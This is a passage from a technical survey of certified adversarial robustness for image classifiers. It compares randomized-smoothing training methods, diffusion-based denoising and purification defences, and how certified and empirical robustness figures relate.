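| 2 | 4 | 12 | 72% | 64% | 56% | 46% |
| 10 | 4 | 44 | 72% | 65% | 56% | 48% |
| 2 | 8 | 24 | 73% | 65% | 56% | 46% |
| 10 | 8 | 88 | 74% | 67% | 57% | 47% |

The attack that uses the least compute provides most of the gain at radius 0.75, but clean accuracy falls by 11 points. Increasing m from 1 to 8 recovers nearly all of that loss. The rows with 11 and 12 passes use about the same compute, but four samples and two steps give nine points more clean accuracy than one sample and ten steps, and five points more at radius 0.5.

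A better attack may not be the only reason a larger m helps. SmoothAdv training uses m noisy copies in both the attack and the weight update, so a larger m also gives the network more noisy images to learn from. Separating the two effects would require varying the number of copies in the attack and in the update independently.

Training with a larger attack budget ε lowers certified accuracy at small radii and raises it at large ones. The next table shows this for σ = 0.50, T = 10 and m = 1.

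| Training | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 65% | 41% | 23% | 9% |
| ε = 0.25 | 62% | 44% | 27% | 14% |
| ε = 0.50 | 63% | 45% | 31% | 19% |
| ε = 1.00 | 55% | 45% | 33% | 24% |
| ε = 2.00 | 49% | 42% | 35% | 26% |

The best budget therefore depends on the radius of interest but need not equal it. At radius 1.0, the network trained with ε = 2.0 did slightly better than the one trained with ε = 1.0.

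Some runs failed completely. With σ = 1.00, ε = 1.0, T = 10 and m = 4, the network certified exactly 10% of images at every radius from 0 to 2.25, as would a classifier that gives every image the same label. At radius 2.25, that 10% exceeds the 8% that the detailed tables list for Gaussian training with the same noise, so a certified accuracy near 10% at a large radius is weak evidence by itself that training worked.

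### Does the number of attack steps matter?

The main results do not isolate the effect of the number of attack steps. For each radius on CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues chose the best network from runs with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 steps, which also varied in σ, ε and m. On ImageNet they compared one-step PGD with two-step DDN, which searches for the nearest adversarial example, so the attack changed along with the number of steps. Two-step DDN had higher certified accuracy at radius 0.5 (56% against 54%), while one-step PGD did better at radius 1.5 (37% against 34%).

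In the detailed CIFAR-10 tables, the number of PGD steps has almost no effect on certified accuracy. With m = 1, the tables report both two-step and ten-step PGD for 16 combinations of σ and ε. Average certified accuracy at radius 0.25 is 53.4% with two steps and 53.1% with ten. At radius 1.0, which only the eight combinations with σ of at least 0.50 can certify, the average is 29.4% in both cases. Intermediate step counts show no trend either. With σ = 0.50 and ε = 1.0, certified accuracy at radius 1.0 was 33% for two steps, 34% for four, 35% for six and 33% for ten.

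The paper's tables are inconsistent about which runs used PGD and which used DDN. These comparisons use the labels in the later tables, which fit the attacks better. Each PGD step has length 2ε/T, so a larger ε should make PGD training much harsher, and the runs labelled PGD in the later tables show this pattern.

Using ten steps instead of two may help a little when the gradient estimate is better. With m = 8, σ = 0.25 and ε = 1.0, ten steps were one or two points better at each radius. With σ = 0.50 and the same ε and m, they were better at some radii and worse at others. Each figure comes from one training run, so differences this small could be due to chance.

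In *SmoothMix*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of the number of attack steps more directly, using a related training method. They trained on MNIST handwritten digits with σ = 1.0 and varied the number and length of the steps while keeping their product at 8.0. All the combinations gave similar certified accuracy, and even a single step of length 8.0 reduced the average certified radius only slightly. Keeping the product constant matters because adding steps of a fixed length also lets the attack travel farther, which has its own effect.

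These results differ from those in ordinary adversarial training, where single-step attacks can cause catastrophic overfitting. Jeong and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples for smoothed classifiers may be easier to find than expected. A plausible reason is that averaging over noise removes the sharp local changes that make a single gradient misleading. The evidence supports training on attacks but does not show that many-step attacks give larger certificates than two-step attacks.

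The number of steps may still matter a lot when testing a classifier. In training, examples only have to be hard enough to improve the network, and the next update can make up for a missed one. But in an evaluation, every missed adversarial example raises the reported robust accuracy.

### Pre-training and unlabelled images

Salman and colleagues also trained their CIFAR-10 networks on more data. They pre-trained networks with SmoothAdv on ImageNet images reduced to 32 × 32 pixels, then replaced the last layer and trained all the weights on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs. In a separate experiment, they added 500,000 unlabelled images to the training set. They labelled these images with an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and, in some runs, gave them less weight than the original data.

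| Training data | Radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 73% | 58% | 38% | 29% | 16% |
| With pre-training | 80% | 62% | 38% | 30% | 16% |
| With unlabelled images | 80% | 63% | 40% | 29% | 17% |
| With both | 81% | 63% | 37% | 29% | 16% |

Extra data raised certified accuracy by seven or eight points at radius 0.25 but by almost nothing from radius 1.0 upwards. The clean accuracy of the best network at radius 0.25 also rose, from 85% to about 90%. Using both sources together was hardly better than using one. The summary of results includes no Gaussian-trained network with the same extra data, so it does not show whether the benefit depends on training with attacks.

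Later work has further improved certified accuracy at small radii by using diffusion models to remove the noise before classification. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, credit this approach with the best results at those radii.

### SmoothMix

SmoothAdv trains the network to classify attacked images correctly. SmoothMix also uses attacked images, but many of them lie so far from the original that their correct label is doubtful, so it trains the network to be less confident about them.

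Training on strong attacks can enlarge certificates because two certified balls with different labels cannot overlap. If an image 3.0 away has another label and a certified radius of 2.0, the original image's radius can be at most 1.0. Jeong and colleagues found that nearby images with a different label and a large certified radius are common. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with σ = 0.5, the correct label had 66% of the vote on average for clean test images, while the leading wrong label had 82% after an attack of length 5.0. The attacked images therefore tended to have larger certified radii than the originals.

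SmoothMix training works as follows:

1. From x, take T steps that raise the SmoothAdv loss, with no fixed limit on the distance from x. Call the result x̃.
2. Draw a mixing weight λ at random between 0 and 1/2, and form the image (1 − λ)x + λx̃.
3. Give the mixed image a target that combines the smoothed classifier's current probabilities for x, with weight 1 − λ, and equal probabilities for all labels, with weight λ.
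4. Add noise and train on this image and target, along with the usual noisy copies of x.

The limit of 1/2 on λ keeps the mixed image closer to x than to x̃. This matters because x̃ sometimes still clearly belongs to the original class, and a target of complete uncertainty would then be wrong. On CIFAR-10, the attack's steps totaled eight times σ in length. For σ = 0.5, the attack can therefore move the image by up to 4.0, twice the largest budget that Salman and colleagues used on that dataset. In the MNIST experiments, a hard limit on the distance made the results worse, though still better than with Gaussian training.

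A second version of SmoothMix replaces the clean image with the result of the first attack step, while keeping the correct label. This adds something close to SmoothAdv training without running another attack. Jeong and colleagues compared all the methods at the same noise level, σ = 0.5:

| Training | Average certified radius | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.525 | 65.7% | 42.8% | 22.0% | 3.9% |
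| SmoothAdv | 0.684 | 65.3% | 49.9% | 33.7% | 12.9% |
| SmoothMix | 0.715 | 65.0% | 49.2% | 34.5% | 18.1% |
| SmoothMix, with one-step attack | 0.737 | 61.8% | 49.5% | 37.2% | 19.8% |

SmoothMix mainly improves certified accuracy at large radii. At radius 0.5, its certified accuracy was slightly below SmoothAdv's. The version with the one-step attack did better at radius 1.0 and above, but its clean accuracy was almost four points lower than with Gaussian training. At σ = 0.25 the differences were smaller, and basic SmoothMix had 77.1% clean accuracy, compared with 76.6% for Gaussian training and 73.4% for SmoothAdv.

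SmoothMix also needs less computation than the heaviest SmoothAdv settings. The CIFAR-10 networks used four attack steps and two noise samples, so the attack takes eight passes. Two noisy copies each of the original and the mixed image would add four, for a total of about 12, compared with 88 for SmoothAdv. Jeong and colleagues found that the number of noise samples, m, had little effect on the average certified radius on MNIST, although using a single sample reduced clean accuracy.

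### Which images benefit

Confidence-aware training (CAT-RS), from 2023, uses different losses for easy and hard images. An image is easy if the network labels most of its noisy copies correctly. On easy images, the method concentrates on the noise that the network handles worst.

*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) compared these methods on CIFAR-10. With σ = 0.5, the average certified radius was 0.56 for Gaussian training, 0.68 for SmoothAdv, 0.74 for SmoothMix and 0.76 for CAT-RS. The Gaussian-trained network in the SmoothMix comparison had a radius of 0.525, so part of the apparent gain from newer methods depends on how well researchers trained the baseline.

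Compared with Gaussian training, the newer methods left more images with a p_A very close to 1, but also more with a p_A close to 0. The larger average radius came from images that the network already classified well, while hard images did worse. A face-recognition system trained this way could protect most faces strongly but never learn to recognise some of the others.

The gradients during training show the same preference. Sun and colleagues compared the average gradient magnitude for easy images, those with p_A above 0.5, with that for hard images. The ratio of easy to hard was 0.45 for Gaussian training, 1.00 for SmoothAdv, 0.99 for SmoothMix and 4.28 for CAT-RS.

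The loss on hard images does not always reduce clean accuracy. Some of Salman and colleagues' SmoothAdv networks matched or exceeded the clean accuracy of Gaussian training at the same noise level, as did SmoothMix at σ = 0.25. But when clean accuracy does fall, the average radius may not reflect it, because raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.7σ to an image's certified radius, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.4 adds nothing.

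To test this explanation, Sun and colleagues designed a training method that explicitly favours easy images. It starts from Gaussian training and makes three changes. After a warm-up period, it discards images whose p_A is below a threshold. It also shows the network images with larger estimated radii more often, and updates these estimates every ten passes through the data using only 16 noisy copies per image. Finally, it uses an attack to modify the noise itself, because a network that already labels nearly every random copy correctly can learn little from random noise.

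This method achieved the highest average certified radius on CIFAR-10 at the time, even though it ignored many of the training images. Sun and colleagues also found that using more steps in the attack on the noise raised certified accuracy at large radii and lowered clean accuracy. The number of steps can therefore matter when the attack changes the noise instead of the image.

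## Enlarging certificates without attacks

Researchers have also made the base classifier's labels more reliable under noise without running attacks. Some methods change the training loss, and others remove the noise before classification.

### Training on the certified radius

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, put the radius formula into the training loss. Like SmoothAdv, MACER uses the soft version of the smoothed classifier, which averages the network's probabilities over k noisy copies of the image instead of counting votes. Let z_A be the average probability of the correct label and z_B the highest average among the other labels. If z_A is the larger, the loss for the image is

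−log z_A + (λσ/2) · max( γ − [ Φ⁻¹(z_A) − Φ⁻¹(z_B) ], 0 ).

The expression in square brackets, multiplied by σ/2, is the certified radius of the soft classifier, so the second term penalises a small radius. The weight λ sets how heavily this penalty counts relative to accuracy. If the soft classifier misclassifies the image, only the first term applies.

The second term gives a much stronger training signal than the first on images that the network already handles well. Suppose σ = 0.25, λ = 12, and two labels have average probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10. Raising the first probability to 0.91 lowers the first term of the loss by 0.011 and the second by 0.18. The slope of Φ⁻¹ grows without limit near 0 and 1, which would make training unstable, so the penalty stops once the bracket reaches γ. Zhai and colleagues set γ = 8, which corresponds to a radius of 4σ, just above the maximum of 3.81σ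 that CERTIFY can return with 100,000 votes.

MACER uses 16 noisy copies of each image and no attack steps. On CIFAR-10, one pass through the training data took 504 seconds, compared with 1,990 for SmoothAdv with ten attack steps and eight noisy copies. Zhai and colleagues trained MACER for almost three times as many passes as SmoothAdv, so its total training time was only 21 hours shorter, at 62 hours compared with 83. When trained for the same number of passes as SmoothAdv, MACER took 21 hours and had an average certified radius of 0.531 at σ = 0.25, compared with 0.538 for SmoothAdv.

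The radius penalty accounts for only part of MACER's improvement over Gaussian training. At σ = 0.25, the average certified radius was 0.416 for the original Gaussian-trained network and 0.556 for MACER. With λ = 0, which removes the penalty but keeps the 16 copies and the longer training, it was 0.488, about halfway between the two. The penalty mattered much more at σ = 0.50, where the average certified radius was 0.491 for the Gaussian-trained network, 0.515 with λ = 0 and 0.726 for MACER.

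### Penalising disagreement between noisy copies

A network that gave the same label to every noisy copy of an image would have a p_A of 1, whichever label it was. Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, train for this directly. Their loss averages two terms over m noisy copies:

(1/m) · Σᵢ [ L( F(x + ηᵢ), y ) + λ · L( F(x + ηᵢ), F̄(x) ) ].

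Here F(x + ηᵢ) is the network's list of label probabilities for one noisy copy, F̄(x) is the average of these lists, and L is the cross-entropy loss. The first term is ordinary Gaussian training. The second penalises differences between each copy's list and the average, as well as an average that is spread over many labels. Penalising this spread is useful because the lists would also agree if the network gave every label the same probability on every copy. On MNIST with σ = 1.0, two penalties that measured only disagreement gave average certified radii of at most 1.68 and 1.71, compared with 1.75 for the cross-entropy penalty.

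Two noisy copies are enough, since using eight raised the average radius on MNIST only from 1.75 to 1.77. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.50, training took 8.7 hours on one graphics card, compared with 4.6 for Gaussian training, 14.1 for MACER and 23.1 for SmoothAdv. MACER also needed about three times as much memory as the other methods.

Accuracy collapses when the weight on consistency, λ, is too large. On MNIST with σ = 1.0, clean accuracy was 92.5% at λ = 20 and 81.6% at λ = 35. At λ = 40, accuracy was 11.3% at every radius up to 2.5, the score a classifier would get by predicting the same digit for every image.

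### Comparison with SmoothAdv at the same noise level

Jeong and Shin certified all these methods on the full CIFAR-10 test set. In the table, "tuned" SmoothAdv is the best network at each noise level among the hundreds released with the original paper, and "fixed" SmoothAdv uses ten steps, eight noise samples and ε = 1.0. The two were nearly identical at σ = 0.25.

| σ | Training | Average certified radius | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
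|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | SmoothAdv | 0.544 | 73.4% | 57.0% | 47.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | MACER | 0.531 | 79.5% | 55.8% | 40.6% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | Consistency, λ = 20 | 0.551 | 75.9% | 57.6% | 46.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | SmoothAdv, fixed | 0.689 | 64.4% | 49.0% | 40.6% | 33.6% | 21.8% |
| 0.50 | SmoothAdv, tuned | 0.717 | 53.1% | 44.9% | 41.0% | 37.2% | 29.1% |
| 0.50 | MACER | 0.691 | 64.2% | 49.9% | 42.3% | 34.8% | 20.2% |
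| 0.50 | Consistency, λ = 10 | 0.725 | 64.8% | 50.9% | 43.8% | 36.4% | 22.8% |
| 1.00 | SmoothAdv, tuned | 0.785 | 45.6% | 38.0% | 34.2% | 30.9% | 24.1% |
| 1.00 | MACER | 0.744 | 41.4% | 35.2% | 32.3% | 29.3% | 23.4% |
| 1.00 | Consistency, λ = 20 | 0.742 | 43.8% | 36.0% | 32.3% | 28.4% | 21.7% |
| 1.00 | SmoothAdv with consistency | 0.799 | 45.2% | 38.1% | 34.6% | 31.1% | 24.3% |

At the two lower noise levels, consistency training matched or beat SmoothAdv at most radii without running an attack. At σ = 1.00, the tuned SmoothAdv network beat both attack-free methods at every radius, and adding the consistency penalty to SmoothAdv helped a little more. On ImageNet, SmoothAdv had a slightly larger average certified radius than consistency training, 0.825 against 0.809 at σ = 0.50 and 1.040 against 1.008 at σ = 1.00. Most of the gain over Gaussian training therefore did not require attacks,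 but attacks still helped in the harder settings.

These results also correct an earlier comparison. Zhai and colleagues had reported a larger average radius for MACER than for SmoothAdv at all three noise levels on CIFAR-10, by 0.005 to 0.018. On the full test set, SmoothAdv has the larger average radius at all three levels. Jeong and Shin traced the discrepancy in MACER's figures to its evaluation code, which by default certified only 500 consecutive test images.

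Both papers judge their networks by certified figures, so they don't show whether accuracy under attack also rose. Cullen and colleagues did attack MACER-trained CIFAR-10 networks, using the certificate-guided attack described earlier. The length of the successful perturbations stayed constant while the certified radii decreased. Cullen and colleagues took this as a sign that better attack settings would find shorter perturbations, so it is weak evidence about the networks themselves.

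### Removing the noise before classification

Someone who uses a classifier through a company's online service cannot retrain it, and retraining is inconvenient for a company that would then have to maintain two versions. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) leaves the classifier unchanged and puts a denoising network in front of it. Together they form the base classifier f. The radius theorem places no conditions on f, so CERTIFY works as before.

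The denoiser only has to remove Gaussian noise of a known strength, whereas many earlier defences tried to recognise or undo adversarial perturbations and failed.

The simplest way to train a denoiser is to minimise the squared difference between its output and the clean image. An output can be close to the clean image by this measure and still lose details that the classifier needs. Salman and colleagues therefore also trained denoisers so that the classifier gives the denoised image the same label as the clean one. This requires gradients from the classifier. When they could not access these, they used other networks as stand-ins, and the resulting denoisers still worked with the unseen classifier. They certified the commercial image classifiers of Azure, Google, AWS and Clarifai in this way.

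On ImageNet at radius 0.5, adding a denoiser raised a standard network's certified accuracy from 4% to 31% without access to the classifier's gradients and to 33% with access. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.25, it raised certified accuracy from 7% to 45% without access and to 56% with access. Training the whole classifier with Gaussian noise gave higher certified accuracy in the same comparison, 52% on ImageNet and 59% on CIFAR-10.

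### Diffusion models as denoisers

Better denoisers already existed in image generation. A diffusion model generates images by starting from pure noise and gradually removing it. It learns to do this by restoring training images corrupted with many different amounts of noise. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) combined a published diffusion model with a published classifier, without training either.

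The two kinds of noise first have to match. At step t, a diffusion model expects an image of the form √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · z, where z is standard Gaussian noise and α_t falls from near 1 towards 0 as t increases. Smoothing produces x + σz. Multiplying this by √α_t gives √α_t · x + √α_t · σz, which has the right amount of noise when α_t · σ² = 1 − α_t, or

σ² = (1 − α_t) / α_t.

Diffusion models usually take pixel values from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as the usual 0 to 1. A noise level of 0.25 on the usual scale is therefore 0.5 on the model's scale, which matches the diffusion step where α_t = 0.8. A radius calculated on the model's scale must be halved to convert it to the usual scale.

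Each vote then takes four steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the image and multiply the result by √α_t.
2. Run the diffusion model once, at step t, to estimate the clean image.
3. Classify the estimate with the ordinary classifier.
4. Record the label.

CERTIFY counts the labels and calculates the radius in the usual way. The next table compares the best certified accuracy at each radius on ImageNet. The Gaussian-trained and SmoothAdv networks come from the earlier sections.

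| Method | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian training | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| SmoothAdv | 56% | 43% | 37% | 27% | 20% |
| Diffusion denoising | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

Clean accuracy also improved, from 65% for the SmoothAdv network to 82.8% for the classifier that certified 71.1% of images at radius 0.5.

The gain disappears at large radii. Carlini and colleagues suggest that when the noise hides most of the image, the diffusion model generates new content that sometimes belongs to another class. The number of votes probably contributes too, since they used 10,000 per ImageNet image and Cohen and colleagues had used 100,000. Certifying radius 3.0 at σ = 1.00 allows at most 3 dissenting votes in 10,000 but about 100 in 100,000, so the allowed error rate is about a third as high with the smaller sample.

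On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues also fine-tuned the classifiers briefly on denoised images, which differ from the clean photographs the classifiers had learned from.

| Method | Radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothAdv, CIFAR-10 data only | 67.4% | 57.6% | 47.8% | 38.3% |
| Diffusion, large pre-trained classifier | 76.7% | 63.0% | 45.3% | 32.1% |
| The same, fine-tuned | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |
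| Diffusion, CIFAR-10 data only, fine-tuned | 76.7% | 63.8% | 49.5% | 36.4% |

The method in the last row uses no images from outside CIFAR-10, so extra data cannot explain its lead of nine points over SmoothAdv at radius 0.25. When SmoothAdv uses extra data, the lead at that radius disappears. Carlini and colleagues list 74.9% for that case, but the original SmoothAdv results include networks with 80% and 81%.

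Running the diffusion model once worked better than running its usual sequence of steps. Each of those steps adds a little noise and fills in new detail, which produces sharper pictures that may no longer show the original object. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) likewise attributes the weakness of multi-step denoising to accumulated errors. A sampler that adds no noise avoids much of this problem. With a standard CIFAR-10 classifier at σ = 1.0, it raised accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it ran the diffusion model 35 times per image.

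Training the denoiser on many noise levels also improves accuracy. Carlini and colleagues trained several diffusion models and measured a classifier's accuracy on the images they denoised at σ = 0.5. It was 60.1% when the diffusion model was trained only on that noise level, 68.1% with three levels and 72.3% with the full range. This helps explain why diffusion models outperform the denoisers of 2020, each of which was trained on a single level.

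The method shifts computation from training to certification. The CIFAR-10 system processed 825 noisy images per second on a modern graphics card, so 100,000 votes took about two minutes per test image. Denoising can also be combined with robust training, as in *DiffSmooth* (2023), which uses diffusion denoising with networks trained for smoothing, adds a second round of smoothing to the denoised image, and reports higher certified accuracy than eight earlier methods.

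### Purification without a certificate

Purification defences such as DiffPure also use a diffusion model to remove added noise, but they do so over many steps and usually classify the result only once. A single classification provides no vote count from which to compute a certificate, so the evidence that these defences are robust comes from failed attacks.

Better attacks discredited much of that evidence. Lee and Kim, in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, attacked several defences on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. To save memory, they calculated gradients through a process that removes the same total amount of noise in fewer steps. The table compares this approach with the gradient methods that earlier evaluations used. DISCO is a different kind of purifier, whose gradient they could calculate directly.

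| Defence | Earlier gradient method | Accuracy | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Adjoint method | 74.4% | 46.8% |
| GDMP | BPDA | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| ADP | BPDA | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| DISCO | BPDA | 47.2% | 0.0% |

The choice of attack mattered as much as the gradient. DiffPure's accuracy was 63.6% under AutoAttack but 46.8% under PGD averaged over the defence's random noise. Another defence, SODEF, reduced accuracy to 49.3%, from 53.7% for the classifier without it.

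When calculating the gradient, BPDA treats the purifier as if it returned its input unchanged. This approximation is reasonable for blurring or JPEG compression, which change a clean image only slightly, but *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) shows that it fails for diffusion models because they make larger, structured changes even to clean images. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested diffusion-based defences against attackers who know the defence's random choices, and concluded that these defences rely on randomness to evade attacks and are poor at removing perturbations.

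Even Lee and Kim's figures were too high for some defences. *ADBM* (2024) points out that Lee and Kim's shortened process does not give the full gradient, and Du and colleagues' exact-gradient attack later lowered DiffPure's accuracy further. Newer work has adopted the stronger tests. *NADD* (2026), which proposes another purifier, follows Lee and Kim's evaluation and warns that the adjoint method can overstate robustness.

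These advances could not lower the certified accuracy of denoised smoothing, because CERTIFY does not depend on an attack. The guarantee covers only changes within the certified ℓ2 radius. In the tests of *TARO*, one of the purifiers that DiffBreak defeated used one-step denoising, the operation that Carlini and colleagues certify, but DiffBreak does not limit the ℓ2 size of its changes.

An evaluator could also certify a purifier by running it many times and counting votes, because its first step adds Gaussian noise, but the certified radii would be small. With 100 noising steps, one of the settings in which *ADBM* tested DiffPure, the noise is about σ = 0.17 for pixel values from 0 to 1. With 100,000 votes, the evaluator could then certify a radius of at most about 0.65, far below the 1.74 needed to cover an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

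At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, Lee and Kim measured 79.5% accuracy for DiffPure under PGD, and Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% accuracy for a different classifier. Because the classifiers differ, subtracting these figures does not give the gap between empirical and certified accuracy for either one. Carlini and colleagues report only certified results, which do not show whether their method also raised accuracy under attack.

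### Choosing the noise level for each image

All the classifiers so far use one noise level σ for every image, although the level that gives the largest radius varies from image to image. If σ were chosen separately for each image, however, a perturbation might change the choice, and the original certificate does not apply to a smoothed classifier with a different σ.

In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun and colleagues solve this by certifying the choice of σ as well. Suppose that the choice cannot change within a distance R_σ of the image, and that the smoothed classifier with the chosen σ has a certified radius of R_c. Within the smaller of these two distances, every altered image gets the same σ and therefore the same label. The procedure has three steps:

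1. A first smoothed classifier, the estimator, chooses σ from a short list such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. CERTIFY gives the radius R_σ for this choice.
2. A second smoothed classifier labels the image using the chosen σ. CERTIFY gives the radius R_c.
3. The certified radius is the smaller of R_σ and R_c.

Each certification gets half of the allowed failure rate α, so the chance that either is wrong is still at most α. Sun and colleagues certified each training image at every σ on the list, with only 100 votes, and trained the estimator to favour the σ values with larger radii. They added Jeong and Shin's consistency penalty to make its choices more stable. The second classifier was a diffusion model followed by an ordinary network.

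The next table gives results on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 votes. Multiscale is an earlier method that selects the largest noise level at which it can certify the image.

| Classifier | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 0.50 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 19.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 1.00 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 14.5% | 7.3% | 4.9% |
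| Multiscale, fine-tuned | 76.5% | 39.2% | 28.5% | 16.0% | 7.9% | 5.3% |
| Dual smoothing | 68.3% | 41.3% | 29.0% | 12.7% | 4.7% | 3.5% |
| Dual smoothing, fine-tuned | 70.5% | 45.3% | 34.2% | 17.8% | 8.8% | 6.7% |

The fine-tuned version certifies more images than Multiscale at every radius above 0 in the table. Sun and colleagues report improvements of 15.6% at radius 0.5 and 20.0% at radius 0.75. These are relative gains, and each corresponds to about six percentage points. Certification took 22.6 seconds per image, 60% longer than with a fixed σ.

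The advantage over a fixed noise level is narrower. The classifier with σ = 0.50 had higher accuracy than dual smoothing at every listed radius up to 1.25, even without fine-tuning. Dual smoothing is two to four points less accurate there, but it certifies some images at radii that σ = 0.50 cannot reach. On ImageNet, the fine-tuned version certified 60.6% at radius 0.5 and 48.0% at 1.0, compared with 64.4% and 52.4% for a fixed σ of 0.50. At radius 2.0 it certified 17.0%, compared with 24.0% for a fixed σ of 1.00. The method suits a user who needs one classifier for a wide range of radii, but someone who cares about a single radius does better with a noise level chosen for it.

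### The highest certified accuracies

The following table lists the highest certified accuracy at several ℓ2 radii among the methods discussed here and those compared by Carlini and colleagues. Newer results may be higher, especially at small radii.

| Dataset | Radius | Certified accuracy | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 81% | SmoothAdv with pre-training and unlabelled images |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 65.5% | Diffusion denoising, fine-tuned |
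| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 40% | SmoothAdv with unlabelled images |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.5 | 30% | SmoothAdv with pre-training |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 71.1% | Diffusion denoising |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 54.3% | Diffusion denoising |
| ImageNet | 2.0 | 30.4% | DRT, an ensemble of several networks |
| ImageNet | 3.0 | 23.4% | DRT |

The table leaves out the 75.2% that Lin and colleagues report for CIFAR-10 at radius 1.0, because their lower bound applies to an approximation of the vote. No single classifier achieves all the figures for either dataset.

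## Whether the two measures rank models alike

The claim that certified and empirical robustness rise together can mean that a classifier's certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack fall similarly as the radius grows, that a training change which raises one also raises the other, or that the model with the higher certified accuracy also has the higher accuracy under attack.

Two measures can rise together without ranking models alike, so each claim needs its own evidence. Suppose model A has 50% certified accuracy and 62% accuracy under attack, while model B has 45% and 66%. The measures rank the models in opposite orders, and neither can establish which model is more robust, because A's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to 62% and B's anywhere from 45% to 66%. A change in training could raise all four figures by five points, and the rankings would still differ.

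### Two curves for one classifier

True robust accuracy cannot rise with the radius, because a larger ball contains every perturbation in a smaller one. Certified accuracy cannot rise either, and accuracy under a competent attack should not. The certified and empirical accuracy curves therefore slope downwards for any classifier, so similar slopes are weak evidence of a closer link between the two measures.

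If the certificates are valid, a model's accuracy under attack cannot be lower than its certified accuracy at the same perturbation budget. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports that its model's accuracy under AutoAttack was above its certified accuracy at every budget. This is a useful check on the proof and the code, but it doesn't show how the two measures vary together.

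*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) plots certified and empirical accuracy against perturbation size for a defence called HyCAS, using ℓ2 certificates and a 20-step ℓ∞ attack. Both accuracies fall along the curves simply because the allowed perturbation grows, although the paper describes the slope as a trade-off between the two kinds of robustness. A more informative result is that raising the noise level σ from 0.25 to 0.50 extended both curves to larger perturbations. Certified accuracy at radius 2.0 rose from 8.5% to 12.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 5.4% to 24.8% on ImageNet. The standard voting procedure cannot certify anything at that radius with σ = 0.25, so these certificates must rely on a different method or scale.

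Distances for individual images are more informative than the curves. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) compared certified radii with the distances at which PGD succeeded, for a network that predicts a number from images of handwritten digits. The PGD distance was 3.4 times the certified radius on average, and most ratios were between 2 and 5. The average excludes 18 images on which PGD reached its search limit without succeeding, so it probably understates the gap.

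If the ratio were the same for every image, the attacked curve would be a stretched copy of the certified one. Because the ratio ranges from 2 to 5, the two measures can rank images differently. An attack succeeds at a radius of 2.0 on an image with a certified radius of 1.0 and a ratio of 2, but needs a radius of 3.0 on an image with a certified radius of 0.6 and a ratio of 5.

### Training on attacks and tolerance of noise

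Some changes in training affect both measures, as SmoothAdv did. In *Towards Bridging the gap between Empirical and Certified Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, Nandy, Saha and colleagues (2021) looked for the same link in networks trained on ordinary PGD attacks without added noise. Such networks become less robust to attacks on test images if they are trained for too long. Nandy and colleagues found that the overtrained networks also had lower certified accuracy, especially at large radii, and concluded that the two measures are closely related.

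That comparison was between networks trained the same way. The order could reverse when the types of training differed. The table shows the average certified radius on CIFAR-10, with every network smoothed at σ = 0.5.

| Training | Average certified radius |
|---|---|
| PGD attacks in ℓ∞ | 0.154 |
| PGD attacks in ℓ2 | 0.367 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.494 |
| SmoothAdv | 0.733 |

Nandy and colleagues describe PGD-trained networks as much stronger under attack than noise-trained ones, but the PGD-trained networks had smaller certificates because they classified noisy images poorly. A network trained on ℓ2 attacks labelled 81.6% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly but only 21.5% of images with noise of σ = 0.5.

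Much of this weakness came from batch normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal signals using averages recorded during training. Heavy noise shifts the signals, so the recorded averages no longer fit. Nandy and colleagues recomputed the averages on noisy images without changing any weights, and accuracy under noise rose from 21.5% to 64.9%. For a network trained only on clean images, the same correction raised accuracy from 10.6% to 22.0%. With corrected averages and the same fixed noise level, both kinds of PGD-trained network had higher certified accuracy than the noise-trained one, and the ℓ2 version performed about as well as SmoothAdv. The benefit of PGD training for certification therefore appeared only after the networks could handle noise.

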